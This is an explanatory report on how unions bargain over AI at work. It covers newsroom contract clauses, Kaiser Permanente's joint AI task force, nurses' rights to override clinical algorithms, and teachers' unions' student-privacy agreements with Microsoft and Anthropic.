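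A company's promise about AI can give staff little protection if it is not in their contract. In 2023 the head of G/O Media said the company would not use AI to replace staff. A month later it laid off the four people who ran Gizmodo en Español and switched to AI translation, according to Poynter (2023). The union had ratified its contract before the AI boom and was still trying to get AI terms added. In April 2026, during the dispute over its rewriting tool, McClatchy removed its public AI guidelines from the Miami Herald's website.

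### What makes a clause enforceable

A clause can also fail because it doesn't cover what the employer did. No newsroom union is publicly known to have lost an AI grievance, but unions rarely publicize their defeats, and Bloomberg Law's *Key principles and strategies* describes labor arbitration as a private process.

A transport union lost a similar argument about notice in 2025. Its contract with Transdev Services required ten days' notice of bulletins or memoranda on new policies or procedures. The company created a new supervisor job without notice, and the arbitrator ruled that a job is neither a policy nor a procedure, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Arbitration/Job Posting (Arb.)* (2025). An employer could make a similar argument about AI by calling a new tool a trial or an update to existing software.

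The disputes at Politico and McClatchy suggest five terms that a newsroom union should try to get in writing. The last column gives sample wording that is not taken from an existing contract.

| Term | Problem it addresses | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| A clear trigger | Politico argued that a tool built by engineers was outside the newsroom | Any AI that produces material for readers or subscribers, whoever builds it |
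| A duty to give notice | Politico treated its tools as experiments | Written notice 60 days before any launch, including a public trial |
| Access to information | McClatchy's unions complained of "limited information and mixed messaging" | The tool's purpose, test results and known errors, and who will check its output |
| A deadline | Politico's journalists waited 464 days for a ruling | A hearing within 30 days of a grievance and a ruling 14 days later |
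| A stated remedy | Politico and the union negotiated for six months after the ruling | The tool goes offline until the employer complies, and the employer pays for each day of the violation |

If Politico's contract had contained these terms, a union grievance filed on March 31, 2025, the latest day Report-Builder could have launched, would have led to a ruling by May 14. Report-Builder would then have gone offline about a year earlier than it did.

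The East Coast dockworkers' contract already has several of these terms, including audits and a $10,000 payment for each day of a violation. At that rate, running Report-Builder from the end of March 2025 until the settlement was announced would have cost Politico about $4.2 million. A newsroom would probably negotiate a much lower figure. An employer can also budget for a fixed sum, unlike the film actors' open-ended damages for synthetic performers.

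Employers have reason to resist such a broad trigger, which would cover automatic captions and translations as well as AI-written articles. A publisher could reasonably refuse to wait 60 days for every software update. The union would probably have to exempt minor uses, and the two sides could then disagree over what counts as minor.

The contract that staff at the digital publisher Ziff Davis negotiated in 2024 avoids some of these arguments. According to Nieman Lab, the contract does not restrict which editorial tasks AI may do, but any content that generative AI creates must have "the editorial review of human beings with editing responsibilities". Since this covers all such content, nobody has to decide what counts as newsgathering or a major change. The rule would also have made Report-Builder impractical, because an editor would have had to review each report before the subscriber saw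 it.

### Other newsrooms

The union called the Politico ruling an important precedent for the whole US news industry. The ruling may influence other cases, but it does not bind other employers or arbitrators. Even within McClatchy, a ruling for the Miami journalists would not settle the grievance in Sacramento, because the company's newsrooms bargain in separate regional groups.

Most journalists have no union contract to enforce. Only about one in six at US news outlets belonged to a union in 2022, according to a Pew Research Center survey that Columbia Journalism Review cites. Another 41 percent said they would join one if they could.

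The national union has tried to reach other employers through their readers. Within days of the Politico ruling, it launched a campaign called News Not Slop, with a week of action and a petition for safeguards and transparency in how newsrooms use AI. Ponsford reports that the campaign wants publishers to use AI for "assistance, not for original work creation" and to give journalists the final say over what they publish. These demands go further than Politico's contract, which doesn't stop the company from publishing AI-written articles if people oversee them.

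The union cannot take a publisher to arbitration over a petition, so it still has to win its demands one contract at a time. In the spring of 2026, journalists at CBS and at VTDigger, a small news site in Vermont, ratified contracts with AI protections, and journalists at ProPublica held a one-day strike partly to get similar protections.

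## Giving workers a say before an AI system is chosen

Politico's contract gave journalists 60 days' notice of a new AI tool, but by then the company would usually have built or bought it. A joint technology committee of union and management members can discuss a tool earlier, while the employer is still deciding what problem to solve and what to buy. The best-documented US example is at Kaiser Permanente, a nonprofit that insures 12.9 million people and treats them in its own hospitals and clinics. In 2025 Kaiser agreed to set up such a committee with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of Kaiser's more than 240,000 employees.

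### What Kaiser and its unions agreed

Kaiser and its unions have had a formal partnership since 1997. They assigned AI to a group of 17 union and 17 management negotiators, who met six times between May and August 2025. Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026) observed the meetings and describe them in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*. They were not complete outsiders, because Thomas Kochan had advised both sides on AI before the talks and both sides could suggest changes to a draft of the report. The researchers praise the deal but acknowledge its gaps.

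Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' contract text *AI and Technology* (2025) creates a ten-person task force, with five members from each side. The intended members include senior union leaders, senior operations managers and executives with experience in technology. They discuss the technology Kaiser already uses, planned rollouts and products it might adopt, and they can bring in academics and other experts. The task force covers any project that affects two or more of Kaiser's regions, and takes up smaller projects only if it agrees to.

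The text sets no deadline for telling the task force about a project and gives the task force's union members no right to demand particular documents, such as a vendor's contract or a tool's error rates. The task force can only make recommendations, and neither side can outvote the other, so Kaiser decides when they disagree. On the East Coast docks, by contrast, a deadlocked technology committee must send the dispute to an arbitrator, and works councils in some European countries have legal rights that the task force lacks. Kaiser's local unions still have their existing rights to notice and bargaining over a tool's impact.

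The union negotiators had wanted firmer terms on several points.

| Issue | What union negotiators sought | What the text provides |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Involvement from "inception", when Kaiser defines the problem | Input at stages that "may include" identifying the problem |
| Tools already in use | A full inventory | Discussion of current technology |
| Human judgment | Protection for staff who disagree with AI, licensed or not | Human evaluation and "the ability to intervene, as appropriate" |
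| AI in hiring and discipline | More information about how Kaiser uses it | A topic the task force may discuss |
| AI that monitors performance | Openness about surveillance | Notice to the union "per local practice" |

Management's objections to the word "inception" were partly practical. Kaiser's regions and departments buy technology separately, and some of its own negotiators did not know who made the decisions. One manager warned that the word would cause grievances, because ideas and pilots start in many places and nobody could say exactly when a project began. That is a reasonable worry about drafting, but unless workers can file a grievance under the clause, they can't use it to force Kaiser to consult anyone. As Kochan and colleagues acknowledge, the opening statement of values contains no clear, enforceable guardrails.

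In June 2025, during the talks, UFCW Local 324 (2025), one of the Alliance's unions, told members that Kaiser "must engage workers early in planning and implementation". After the deal, UNAC/UHCP's *National Tentative Agreements* (2026) listed a voice for workers in new technology among the gains, but the text does not oblige Kaiser to act on what workers say.

An older agreement protects Alliance members against layoffs when Kaiser restructures or changes technology. The AI text refers to that agreement, and the negotiators spent little time on job losses because they regarded the matter as settled. The layoff protection makes an advisory committee much easier for a union to accept, since members have less to lose if management ignores their advice. A union that copied the task force without this protection would get a much weaker deal.

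The AI terms survived a pay dispute that included a five-day strike, a four-week strike by UNAC/UHCP, and Kaiser's withdrawal from national bargaining. The parties attached the terms to each local contract instead. Kaiser Permanente's *Alliance unions ratify new contracts* (2026) announced the ratification of 52 agreements on April 16. The task force was due within 120 days of ratification, so by mid-August at the latest. As of early December, neither side appeared to have announced that the task force had met.

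### A sepsis alert at Kaiser

Suppose Kaiser is considering software to warn nurses at hospitals in Southern California and Hawaii when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.

Ideally, an idea for using AI would start on a ward. Kaiser has more than 3,500 unit-based teams, in which a department's staff and managers meet regularly to improve how they work. One team might record in a shared project tracker that nurses are catching sepsis too late on night shifts. Kaiser is upgrading the tracker so that the whole organization can see AI pilots, according to MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal*. The agreement doesn't make clear who would take the idea from the tracker to the task force.

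The software falls within the task force's remit because it would affect two regions. The union members could ask how many alerts are false and who has to respond to them. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser's hospital in Modesto, California, estimates that about half the alerts from its central monitoring team are false, yet staff must check every one, according to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*. At that rate, if a hospital got 40 alerts a day and each check took ten minutes, nurses would spend 200 minutes a day on false alarms. Kaiser told the magazine that it tests these systems rigorously and that care teams make the decisions.

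The union members might recommend a higher threshold for alerts, which would reduce false alarms but could miss more real cases. They might also ask for a trial on one ward, or for alerts that explain what set them off. Kaiser could accept all of this or buy the software unchanged. The local unions could then bargain over its effects, such as how many nurses each shift needs to answer the alerts.

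Once the software is running, a nurse who thinks an alert is wrong can cite the agreement's phrase about intervening "as appropriate" and the professional duties of a nursing license. Management argued during the talks that licensing already protected human judgment, but licensing does little for the many Alliance members who have no license. If the software also timed how quickly each nurse responded, Kaiser would have to inform the union, but any dispute over that notice would go through the local contract.

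If Kaiser introduced the same software in Southern California alone, it would not have to bring it to the task force at all.

### Nurses who want the power to refuse

National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses, wants more than an advisory role. In 2024 it called for an immediate pause on new AI in health care. Its California affiliate demanded that workers be "empowered to decide whether and how AI is deployed", 404 Media reported. The affiliate represents Kaiser's nurses in Northern California but does not belong to the Alliance, so a tool could go through the task force and then reach nurses whose union has no seat on it.

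The NNU objects partly because of staffing. Mills Rodrigo explains that the union would rather have more nurses than technology that makes their jobs easier, and that it cites research linking lower patient loads to fewer deaths. The union might therefore oppose even an accurate tool if a hospital bought it instead of hiring more nurses.

The union's main evidence on safety is its 2024 survey of 2,300 members. About half said their hospitals used AI to score how much care each patient needs. About two-thirds of nurses said the scores did not match their own assessments, and 29 percent said they could not override the software when they disagreed, according to National Nurses United. Advisory Board (2024) reports that where software predicted outcomes such as the risk of complications, 40 percent said they could not change its scores.

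The respondents belonged to a union campaigning on the issue, and a mismatch does not show whether the nurse or the software was right. The figures on overriding scores are more persuasive, because a nurse can see whether a program accepts a correction. These scores also affect staffing. A Kaiser nurse in San Francisco complained that the software gave her credit for educating patients only when they were about to go home, although she did it throughout their stay. If a hospital staffs by such a score, it will underestimate how many nurses it needs.

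An alert can also put pressure on a nurse who has good reason to doubt it. Scientific American reports that Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with very low blood pressure. He was still listening to the ambulance report when the hospital's software flagged possible sepsis. The charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. When Hart examined the woman, he saw that she had a dialysis catheter, which meant her kidneys might not cope with the fluids, and he refused to start them. A doctor who overheard them ordered a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

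One case can't show how often this happens, but researchers have also found that a widely used sepsis model from Epic, an electronic health records company, was much less accurate than its marketing suggested. Epic points to studies in which the model improved outcomes, and has since released a version it considers better.

More recent complaints concern speed and staffing as well as accuracy. *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (The Markup, 2026) reports that call-center nurses think Kaiser's tools put speed and savings ahead of safety. *Mental Health Workers Say Algorithmic Triage Is Hurting Patients* (Romeo, 2026) links AI triage and cuts in triage staff to dangerous delays and missed diagnoses. If both changes happen together, it is hard to tell how much of the harm the software causes. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) finds that hospitals often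 expect nurses to use untested tools without telling them who is responsible for errors.

### A contract right to disregard an algorithm

Some New York nurses now have a contract right to act as Hart did. About 15,000 members of the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA) struck three hospital systems for 41 days in early 2026, according to AJMC's *Historic NYC Nursing Strike Ends With 3-Year Contract Wins* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the deal at one of them, NewYork-Presbyterian, included AI safeguards for the first time. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), a critic of the settlement, says one term lets nurses use their clinical judgment when they disagree with an AI recommendation.

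At Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, management may not require nurses to use AI that overrides reasonable clinical decisions. It must also meet with the union if AI reduces staffing or undermines patient care, according to The Rupture Brief's *Montefiore Nurses File a Second Grievance Over Jobs Sent to Datavant* (2026).

A clause like Montefiore's would have given Hart a defense if his hospital had disciplined him. But Hart's order came from a charge nurse following a protocol, so the hospital could have argued that a person, not the AI, had overruled him. An arbitrator might also have had to decide whether his decision was "reasonable", which is a medical question. A better clause would cover any order or protocol that an AI alert triggers. It would also require software to let nurses correct its scores, since a nurse's right to use judgment at the bedside does not change a staffing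 level the hospital has already set.

Hospitals sometimes promise the same thing in their own policies. Mount Sinai Health System's *MSHS AI Implementation and Use Policy* (2025) requires that users be able to override any decision an AI tool makes. Like a newsroom's AI policy, a hospital's policy protects staff less than a contract term would.

The right to depart from an algorithm does not protect a nurse's job. Months after the strike, Montefiore laid off twelve nurses who reviewed insurance denials and moved their work to an outside company, Datavant. In *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026), the union NYSNA accused Montefiore of replacing them with AI-powered software. The hospital called the technology a "nonclinical program that helps facilitate the paperwork process", according to the Bronx Times article *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI*. One nurse told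 the paper that management had denied it was AI.

In its first grievance, which became public in July, the union argued that Montefiore should have met with it before sending layoff notices. The duty to meet applies only to AI, so the case could depend on how the hospital describes the software. A duty covering any software or contractor that takes over nurses' work would have avoided an argument over whether the software is AI.

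### When hospitals ask and when they listen

In 2023, UC Davis Health in California planned to put BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks vital signs, on patients in its bone marrow transplant unit. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative, used a right in the union's contract to request a meeting before the rollout, Scientific American reports. Managers told the nurses that the device could help detect strokes caused by bleeding in the brain. Beebe objected that it measured heart rate, temperature and breathing, which change late in such a stroke, and could not detect early signs such as slurred speech.

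The hospital went ahead with the pilot anyway. After about a year it dropped BioButton because the alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors. According to Beebe, nurses were noticing the sickest patients' problems faster than the device did. The hospital may have dropped the device without any union involvement, but the nurses had identified a serious weakness before any patient wore it, so listening to them might have saved the hospital a year.

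| Contract | When nurses get a say | What happens if they object |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiser and the Alliance | No fixed point | Kaiser decides, and local unions can bargain over the effects |
| UC Davis Health | Before rollout, if the union requests a meeting | The hospital can go ahead |
| Montefiore | When AI reduces staffing or undermines care | The two sides must meet, and the union can file a grievance if they don't |
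| Mission Hospital, North Carolina | Before the hospital uses AI | The union can refuse, according to the NNU |

Mission's 2024 contract appears to give nurses the strongest position. Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts* reports that, according to the NNU, the hospital can't use AI without union approval. But even a veto may be hard to apply, because Epic has built AI into record systems that hospitals already own. A committee that reviews purchases could miss a feature added in an update. Nurses at Northwell's South Shore University Hospital in New York also review AI before the hospital introduces it, a right that Pat Kane, NYSNA's executive director, calls a first for nurses' contracts in the state.

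Kaiser's managers doubted that busy union representatives could evaluate complicated technology. Few union members can audit a model, but the managers also lacked relevant knowledge. Most of the managers in the negotiations did not choose technology or run clinical departments, and Kochan and colleagues noticed that nurses' stories about failed tools sometimes surprised them. A good committee needs both someone who can question a vendor's statistics and someone who knows what happens when an alarm goes off at 3 a.m. The Kaiser text allows for outside experts but does not set aside money for them.

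The more serious danger is that union leaders end up promoting decisions they did not make. The task force's expected outcomes include "accelerated" implementation of AI, and its duties include publicizing the value of working together on technology. The text does not mention recommending that Kaiser not buy a tool, although the members could do so. The researchers also found that union representatives could calm workers' fears because workers trusted them. This helps Kaiser if a tool is good, but if the tool is bad, the same trust could delay objections that nurses need to make for their patients' sake. Publishing the union members' recommendations and Kaiser's reasons for rejecting any of them would reduce this risk.

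Kaiser still has good reasons to consult early. Both sides described tools that had problems because nobody had asked the people who would use them, and the union negotiators argued that early advice would catch such problems and speed up adoption. Nigam Shah, the chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, initially hired doctors and no nurses for his team. He now advises hospitals to ask nurses first and to believe the nurse if a nurse and a doctor disagree. At Mount Sinai, a wound-care nurse proposed a tool that predicts which patients will develop bedsores, and an executive there says its rate of use is high partly because she trained her colleagues.

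There is little evidence from Kaiser so far. Kaiser Permanente (2019) credited its unit-based teams with shorter pharmacy waits in Sacramento and fewer unnecessary emergency visits in Colorado, but the company chose these examples itself, and neither involved AI. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* describes how the parties reached their deal but not how patients or workers have fared under it. The research funder behind Equitable Growth's *Bringing Worker Voice into the Development, Design, and Use of AI* (2025) has provided $70,000 to study whether jointly negotiated AI strategies improve jobs and care at Kaiser.

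## Choosing between refusal and agreement in schools

Kaiser's unions agreed to help management introduce AI, while National Nurses United wanted the power to refuse it. US teachers' unions have split in a similar way. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the second-largest, takes money from AI companies to train its members and has persuaded two of those companies to sign binding privacy rules. The Massachusetts Teachers Association (MTA), with 117,000 members, wants to keep AI out of public education until people fully understand its risks. The MTA is a state affiliate of the largest teachers' union, the National Education Association (NEA), whose policy falls between the AFT's and the MTA's.

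The AFT wants some bans too. In May 2026 it called for an end to student-facing AI (tools that pupils use themselves) in elementary schools and to all screens through second grade, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions sign binding AI safety and privacy agreement with Anthropic* (2026). It also wants to bar children under 16 from using companion chatbots, which simulate friendship. The unions disagree mostly about older pupils and about whether to make deals with the companies.

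### An academy paid for by AI companies

In July 2025 the AFT and its New York City affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers (UFT), launched the National Academy for AI Instruction, which trains teachers to use AI. A five-year, $23 million partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic supports the academy, according to *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026). *New National Academy for AI Instruction to Provide Free AI Training* (THE Journal, 2025) reports a target of 400,000 educators, about a tenth of US teachers, who together would reach more than 7.2 million students.

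If the academy meets that target, it will have cost $57.50 per educator, or a little over $3 per student. The union gets cheap training, and the companies get an even cheaper way to reach classrooms.

The AFT's reasons were partly political. In its email announcing the academy, the union cited the Trump administration's hostility to public education. It had already been working with Microsoft on AI, and in 2024 it had published nine principles for using technology in schools. Those principles were not binding, and the AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, later dismissed anything short of legally enforceable terms as "simply a wish list".

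### What Microsoft promised

The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) is a 31-page agreement between the academy and Microsoft. Other AI companies can also sign it. Weingarten and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, signed the first enforceable version on September 7, 2026.

Its firmest terms concern data. Microsoft may not train AI models on anything that pupils or teachers type, upload or generate, even with names removed. The only exception is safety work, such as improving a filter that detects threats of self-harm. Microsoft also cannot sell the data or use it for advertising. It generally has 180 days to delete data after a district asks.

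Microsoft may still use "telemetry", de-identified technical data about how its products run, to improve those products, but not to train generative models or build profiles of users. Sparks points out that AI can often re-identify people by combining pieces of anonymous information. A teacher's notes on a dyslexia program and a pupil's essay about a family vacation might together be enough to identify someone. So the limits on how Microsoft can use telemetry matter more than its promise to remove names.

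Under the agreement, the AI may not make decisions for teachers or pupils without allowing for "meaningful human review or prior approval". Districts can switch products on or off by age and grade. Features that act outside Microsoft's systems, such as those that send messages, must be off for pupils unless an administrator enables them. Companion features are banned altogether.

Microsoft must also publish a plain-language account of how its products work, what data trained them and how they fail. Within a year it must pay for a peer-reviewed study of how well AI products serve different groups of pupils. The academy or a university chooses the researchers, and Microsoft cannot edit or delay their findings.

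Under the agreement, all covered data, including every prompt and file, "belongs exclusively" to the district and its students. This includes what teachers create, so a district could cite the wording to claim a teacher's lesson plans. The term is meant to keep Microsoft from claiming them, and it does not settle ownership between teacher and district. But a teacher who wants to keep that work would be safer with a clause in the collective agreement.

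### Which schools it covers and who can sue

The agreement covers only AI products that a company designs and markets primarily for education. It explicitly excludes general-purpose products for tasks such as search, communication and office work, even when a school buys them. Microsoft could therefore argue that the agreement does not cover a standard workplace assistant when a pupil uses it to write an essay.

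Accounts differ on whether districts must ask for the protections. Sparks reports that the standard would apply to existing Microsoft contracts from November 1. The agreement binds Microsoft only toward customers who have "opted in" and gives it 90 days from signing, until December 6, to make the terms available on request. Microsoft's *AI Safety and Privacy Standard Fact Sheet* likewise describes the standard as something schools can incorporate into their agreements. A district that wants to be able to enforce the terms should get them into its own contract.

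| Who | What they can do if Microsoft breaks the rules |
|---|---|
| A district with the terms in its contract | Cancel the contract if Microsoft doesn't fix a serious breach, and seek damages |
| A district without them | Use whatever rights its existing contract and the law provide |
| The academy or the AFT | Demand a fix, seek a court order or damages, and publicly remove Microsoft from the standard |
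| A parent, pupil or teacher | Complain to the district or the union; the agreement gives them no right to enforce it |

The last row matters because FERPA, the federal law on student records, does not let parents sue either. Even a district could find damages hard to prove. If Microsoft trained a model on 10,000 pupils' essays, the pupils would lose privacy, but the district might lose no money. The agreement sets no fixed penalty like the dockworkers' $10,000 a day. If someone discovered the training, a court order to stop it would probably be more useful than damages.

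Finding out would be difficult because most of the independent certifications the agreement requires assess how a company manages security and privacy in general. The main evidence on training is a yearly statement that a senior Microsoft officer must sign if the academy asks for one. Microsoft doesn't expect to have the certification for managing AI until the end of 2027, when about eight months of the agreement's two-year term will be left.

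Microsoft can also leave the national agreement on 60 days' notice, which is another reason for districts not to rely on it alone. The bans on selling data and training on it would survive, and a district that had written the other terms into its own contract would have a separate claim to them.

### Anthropic's version

On November 10, 2026, the AFT and UFT announced that Anthropic had signed too. Modan (2026), in *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions*, reports that the terms took effect that day and apply to Anthropic's existing agreements with school districts. The AFT says they apply automatically wherever a district uses Anthropic's Claude for Teachers, and that this covers thousands of schools.

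The National Academy for AI Instruction's agreement with Anthropic has the same ban on training and two-year term as Microsoft's. It likewise refers to customers who have "opted in", so a district would be wise to get written confirmation that coverage is automatic.

Teachers who signed up on their own may have less protection. Anthropic offers individual US teachers free accounts through July 30, 2028, according to its Claude for Teachers announcement, and began a separate service for schools and districts in August 2026. The agreement defines an educational product as one used under an agreement between "the educational entity" and the company, and a teacher's personal account does not clearly meet this definition. Anthropic promises in *Claude for Teachers, now available for U.S. K-12 schools and districts* not to train models on Claude for Teachers data, though it could change that policy.

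Sparks reports that a month after launching the product, Anthropic clarified that teachers who uploaded student work might violate FERPA unless their district had approved it.

Two signatures also leave much of the market uncovered. Google is the dominant provider of education technology in US schools, and in September it had not said whether it would offer similar protections (Gecker, 2026, *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students*). OpenAI, which also funds the academy, said then that it was discussing an agreement. Other companies, such as MagicSchool AI and SchoolAI, have sold AI tools for teachers for years (Education Week, 2026). A district can add the standard to its contract with one of them only if that company agrees.

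### Why these are not collective agreements

The AFT negotiated both agreements with suppliers, not employers. The Microsoft agreement states that it imposes no obligations on school districts and does not require them to change how they use the products. Teachers cannot file grievances under it, and it contains no terms on jobs, pay or class sizes.

This limits what the agreement can do about the uses of AI that teachers may fear most. It lists several prohibited uses, including grading without human review, automated discipline and surveillance to predict behavior. But the list covers what the academy will teach educators not to do. If a district decides to score its teachers with AI, the union will have to stop it through bargaining or the law.

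The AFT's *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a resolution adopted in July 2026, calls for a legal right to bargain over AI, from evaluation and purchase to oversight. The union also promises to fight for workers' right to refuse "unnecessary, unsafe or untested" systems that an employer adopts without consulting them, and to defend those who do refuse. Neither company agreement contains a right to refuse, and neither company could grant one, because the district is the employer that might punish a teacher for refusing.

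### The campaign in Massachusetts

The Massachusetts Teachers Association prefers to stop student-facing AI before discussing terms. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech Campaign Toolkit* calls for a moratorium on all student-facing generative AI from preschool to twelfth grade. It also describes "AI literacy", the idea that schools should teach pupils to understand and use AI, as a "Trojan Horse" for privatizing public education.

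The toolkit gives local unions the documents to run a campaign, starting with a survey of members. The union can then use a sample letter to ask the district for its AI policies, a list of every AI program it uses or has decided to use, the data each one collects, and the job titles of employees who do related work. Massachusetts requires public employers to give unions the information they need to represent their members, so a district can't simply ignore the letter. The union could use the answers as a baseline for spotting AI added through software updates, as has happened with hospital record systems.

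A formal demand to bargain comes next, with sample contract language for teachers, school support staff, university faculty and other university employees. The Somerville Educators' Union, whose plan the toolkit includes, wants an immediate pause on all generative AI and on agentic AI (systems that take actions) until the two sides agree on contract language and policies for students. This goes further than the MTA's moratorium because it would also stop teachers' own use.

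Somerville's union says that AI is a mandatory subject of bargaining and not a matter for the school committee, the elected board that runs a district. The union is probably right about AI that evaluates teachers or adds to their workload. Its case is weaker for the choice of programs pupils use, because a district can call that education policy. Massachusetts also bans teacher strikes, so the union could not legally walk out if the district refused.

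In that situation, the toolkit also suggests asking the school committee to act on its own authority. It offers sample resolutions for a moratorium on student-facing AI, for a moratorium combined with a process for approving AI tools, and for the approval process alone. A committee that would never vote for a ban might accept the last one. But a committee can repeal a resolution at its next meeting, so a resolution, like a newsroom's AI policy, protects staff less than a contract clause does.

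No Massachusetts school committee is publicly known to have adopted one of these resolutions. In Springfield, the campaign has targeted a pilot program that Alpha Schools, a company known for teaching core subjects with AI software, tried to introduce at a middle school. *Educators, Parents Oppose an AI Intrusion into Public Schools* (McLennan, 2026), an article for the MTA, describes how educators organized against it. *SEZP, union debate AI in Springfield classrooms* (Heinonen, 2026) reports that the dispute had become an "outright controversy" in the city by October.

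McLennan complains that companies introduce AI in ways that require pupils and teachers to opt out. A moratorium reverses that, because nothing new reaches pupils until someone has made a case for it. This is an advantage over the AFT's agreements, which regulate a product after a district has decided to use it.

### The NEA and the two big-city bans

The MTA's national union, the National Education Association (NEA), is much more welcoming to AI. NEA delegates approved a policy statement on July 4, 2024 (Schultz, 2024, *NEA Approves AI Guidance, But It's Vital for Educators to Tread Carefully*). Under the statement, educators must stay at the center of education and AI should be backed by evidence. The NEA's *Sample School Board Resolution on AI Issues* (2025) lists possible benefits such as tutoring, personalized lessons and automation of routine tasks. An NEA sample policy would have districts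 make all students "fully AI literate", with a committee to oversee AI and a review at least once a year.

A school board could thus receive one draft from the national union that promotes AI literacy and another from the state union that keeps generative AI away from pupils. Some Massachusetts members seem to prefer the national union's approach. In April 2026 a delegate moved that the state union publicize the NEA's principles, according to the Massachusetts Teachers Association's *NEA task force and policy on AI* (2026).

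The largest restrictions so far have come from school districts. In September 2026, New York City and Los Angeles each announced a one-year halt to student use of AI. New York still permits tightly controlled pilots in high schools, and Los Angeles mainly restricts generative AI on district-owned devices, according to Ross's *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean* (2026).

Michael Mulgrew, the UFT's president, supports New York's ban even though his union helped launch the academy and announced both company agreements. He wants teachers with AI training to review the available materials before the city considers lifting the ban. The AFT has claimed some credit for the bans in both cities, describing them as similar to its own framework.

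Both cities have restricted AI in schools before. Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York blocked it on school devices a month later. By May 2023 New York's chancellor was ready to "embrace" it, and in August Los Angeles was considering looser rules (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*).

### Clauses for schools and universities

Weingarten told reporters that AI would come up in "virtually every contract negotiation" in 2026 (Education Week, 2026). A year earlier, both national unions were in the early stages of turning their guidelines into models for workplaces (Education Week, 2025). The AFT now has a template for contract language on generative AI, updated in May 2026 (AFT's AI toolkit, 2026). Much of the wording that education unions have published still consists of templates and opening proposals that no employer has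 signed.

One of the strictest proposals is the Professional Staff Union's *Workload Proposal 5* (2024), which the union gave the University of Massachusetts in December 2024. It would bar the university from using generative AI "to perform work that would otherwise be done by a bargaining unit member", but would let members use it to help with their own jobs. The ban resembles the carpenters' claim to cutting doors.

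The proposal has two gaps. It defines generative AI as software that responds to prompts in ordinary language, so it would not cover a program that ranks applicants by predicted grades. And if AI lets one academic adviser handle twice as many students, the university could leave the next adviser opening unfilled without having the AI do any work on its own. A minimum number of advisers per thousand students would be harder to avoid.

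Other models focus on who sees a system before the employer buys it. The *Resource Guide for Addressing AI in Higher Education* (2026) from the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) suggests an elected board of faculty, staff and students with access to every stage of procurement. Model terms from ISEA (2026), the NEA's affiliate in Iowa, would require the employer to give a joint committee all the information it needs, including algorithms and datasets, and to train its members. The committee would be advisory and would not limit the union's right to bargain or file grievances. Kaiser's task force has no comparable right to documents.

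Suppose a school district wants an AI tutor to lead the reading groups that classroom aides now run for eight-year-olds. The result depends heavily on which kind of rule the union has won.

| Rule in force | Can the district use the tutor? | What happens to the aides? |
|---|---|---|
| Company agreement, written into the district's contract | Yes, with limits on data and no companion features | The agreement has no terms on jobs |
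| Joint committee on the ISEA model | Yes, after giving the committee information | The union can still bargain over any mandatory subject, such as hours |
| Work clause on the University of Massachusetts model | Not in place of the aides | They keep the reading groups |
| Moratorium on student-facing AI | No | The tutor cannot replace them until the moratorium ends |

The company agreement is the only one of the four with detailed rules on what the supplier does with the children's data, but it does nothing for the aides. A union that wanted to protect both the data and the aides would need this agreement and a clause in its own contract.

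### Whether the companies' money compromises the AFT

The AFT argues for making deals with AI companies because AI is already in schools and governments have done little to regulate it. With 1.8 million members, the union has the teachers' trust that AI companies want. In return, it got a ban on training AI with pupils' data, which a district in any state can put in its contract. The union would not have got this by refusing to talk to Microsoft, and a district with 2,000 pupils could hardly have negotiated it alone.

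One objection is that the academy polices its own funders. Microsoft and Anthropic pay for the academy, which signed the agreements, can demand Microsoft's yearly statement and can expel a company from the standard. The AFT can also expel a company, but its president signed the Microsoft agreement on the academy's behalf, so the AFT is not much of an independent check. Districts are a better check because they can enforce their own contracts without asking the academy.

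Company funding has not silenced the AFT. Its July resolution demands a "tech tax" on AI profits and opposes student-facing AI in elementary schools, a product its funders presumably want to sell. It is harder to know what the union might have asked for without the money, but it might, for example, have refused to exempt general-purpose products. In *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the AFT wants research on AI "free from corporate influence or industry funding", yet it promotes the company-funded academy as a trusted source of research as well as training.

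Secrecy makes the problem worse. *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25* (2025), a critical compilation from public sources, found that neither the union's contracts with technology companies nor a full account of the money was public. The AFT has since published the privacy agreements. It could also publish the funding contracts and protect the academy's curriculum, as the Microsoft agreement protects its researchers, by barring funders from choosing the staff or editing the material.

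Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told Gecker that the safeguards are meaningful but that schools may take good privacy rules as a reason to use the product. That would be a mistake, because an AI tutor can keep every pupil's data safe and still teach badly. The agreement's description of itself as a "seal of excellence" encourages this mistake.

### What pupils lose while schools wait

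Supporters of a moratorium argue that mistakes with children are hard to undo. A school that waits can still adopt a good AI tutor next year, but a class that spends a year having chatbots write its essays can't get that year back. A ban is also easier to check than a promise about training data, since a teacher can see whether pupils are using a chatbot.

But waiting can also cause permanent harm. If an AI tutor would have helped a struggling nine-year-old learn to read this year, the child can't get that year back. The size of the loss depends on how well the tools work, and studies of older tools may underestimate it because AI is improving so quickly. A moratorium should at least exempt pupils who clearly benefit, such as those with disabilities. The AFT's proposed screen ban for the youngest children includes an exception of this kind.

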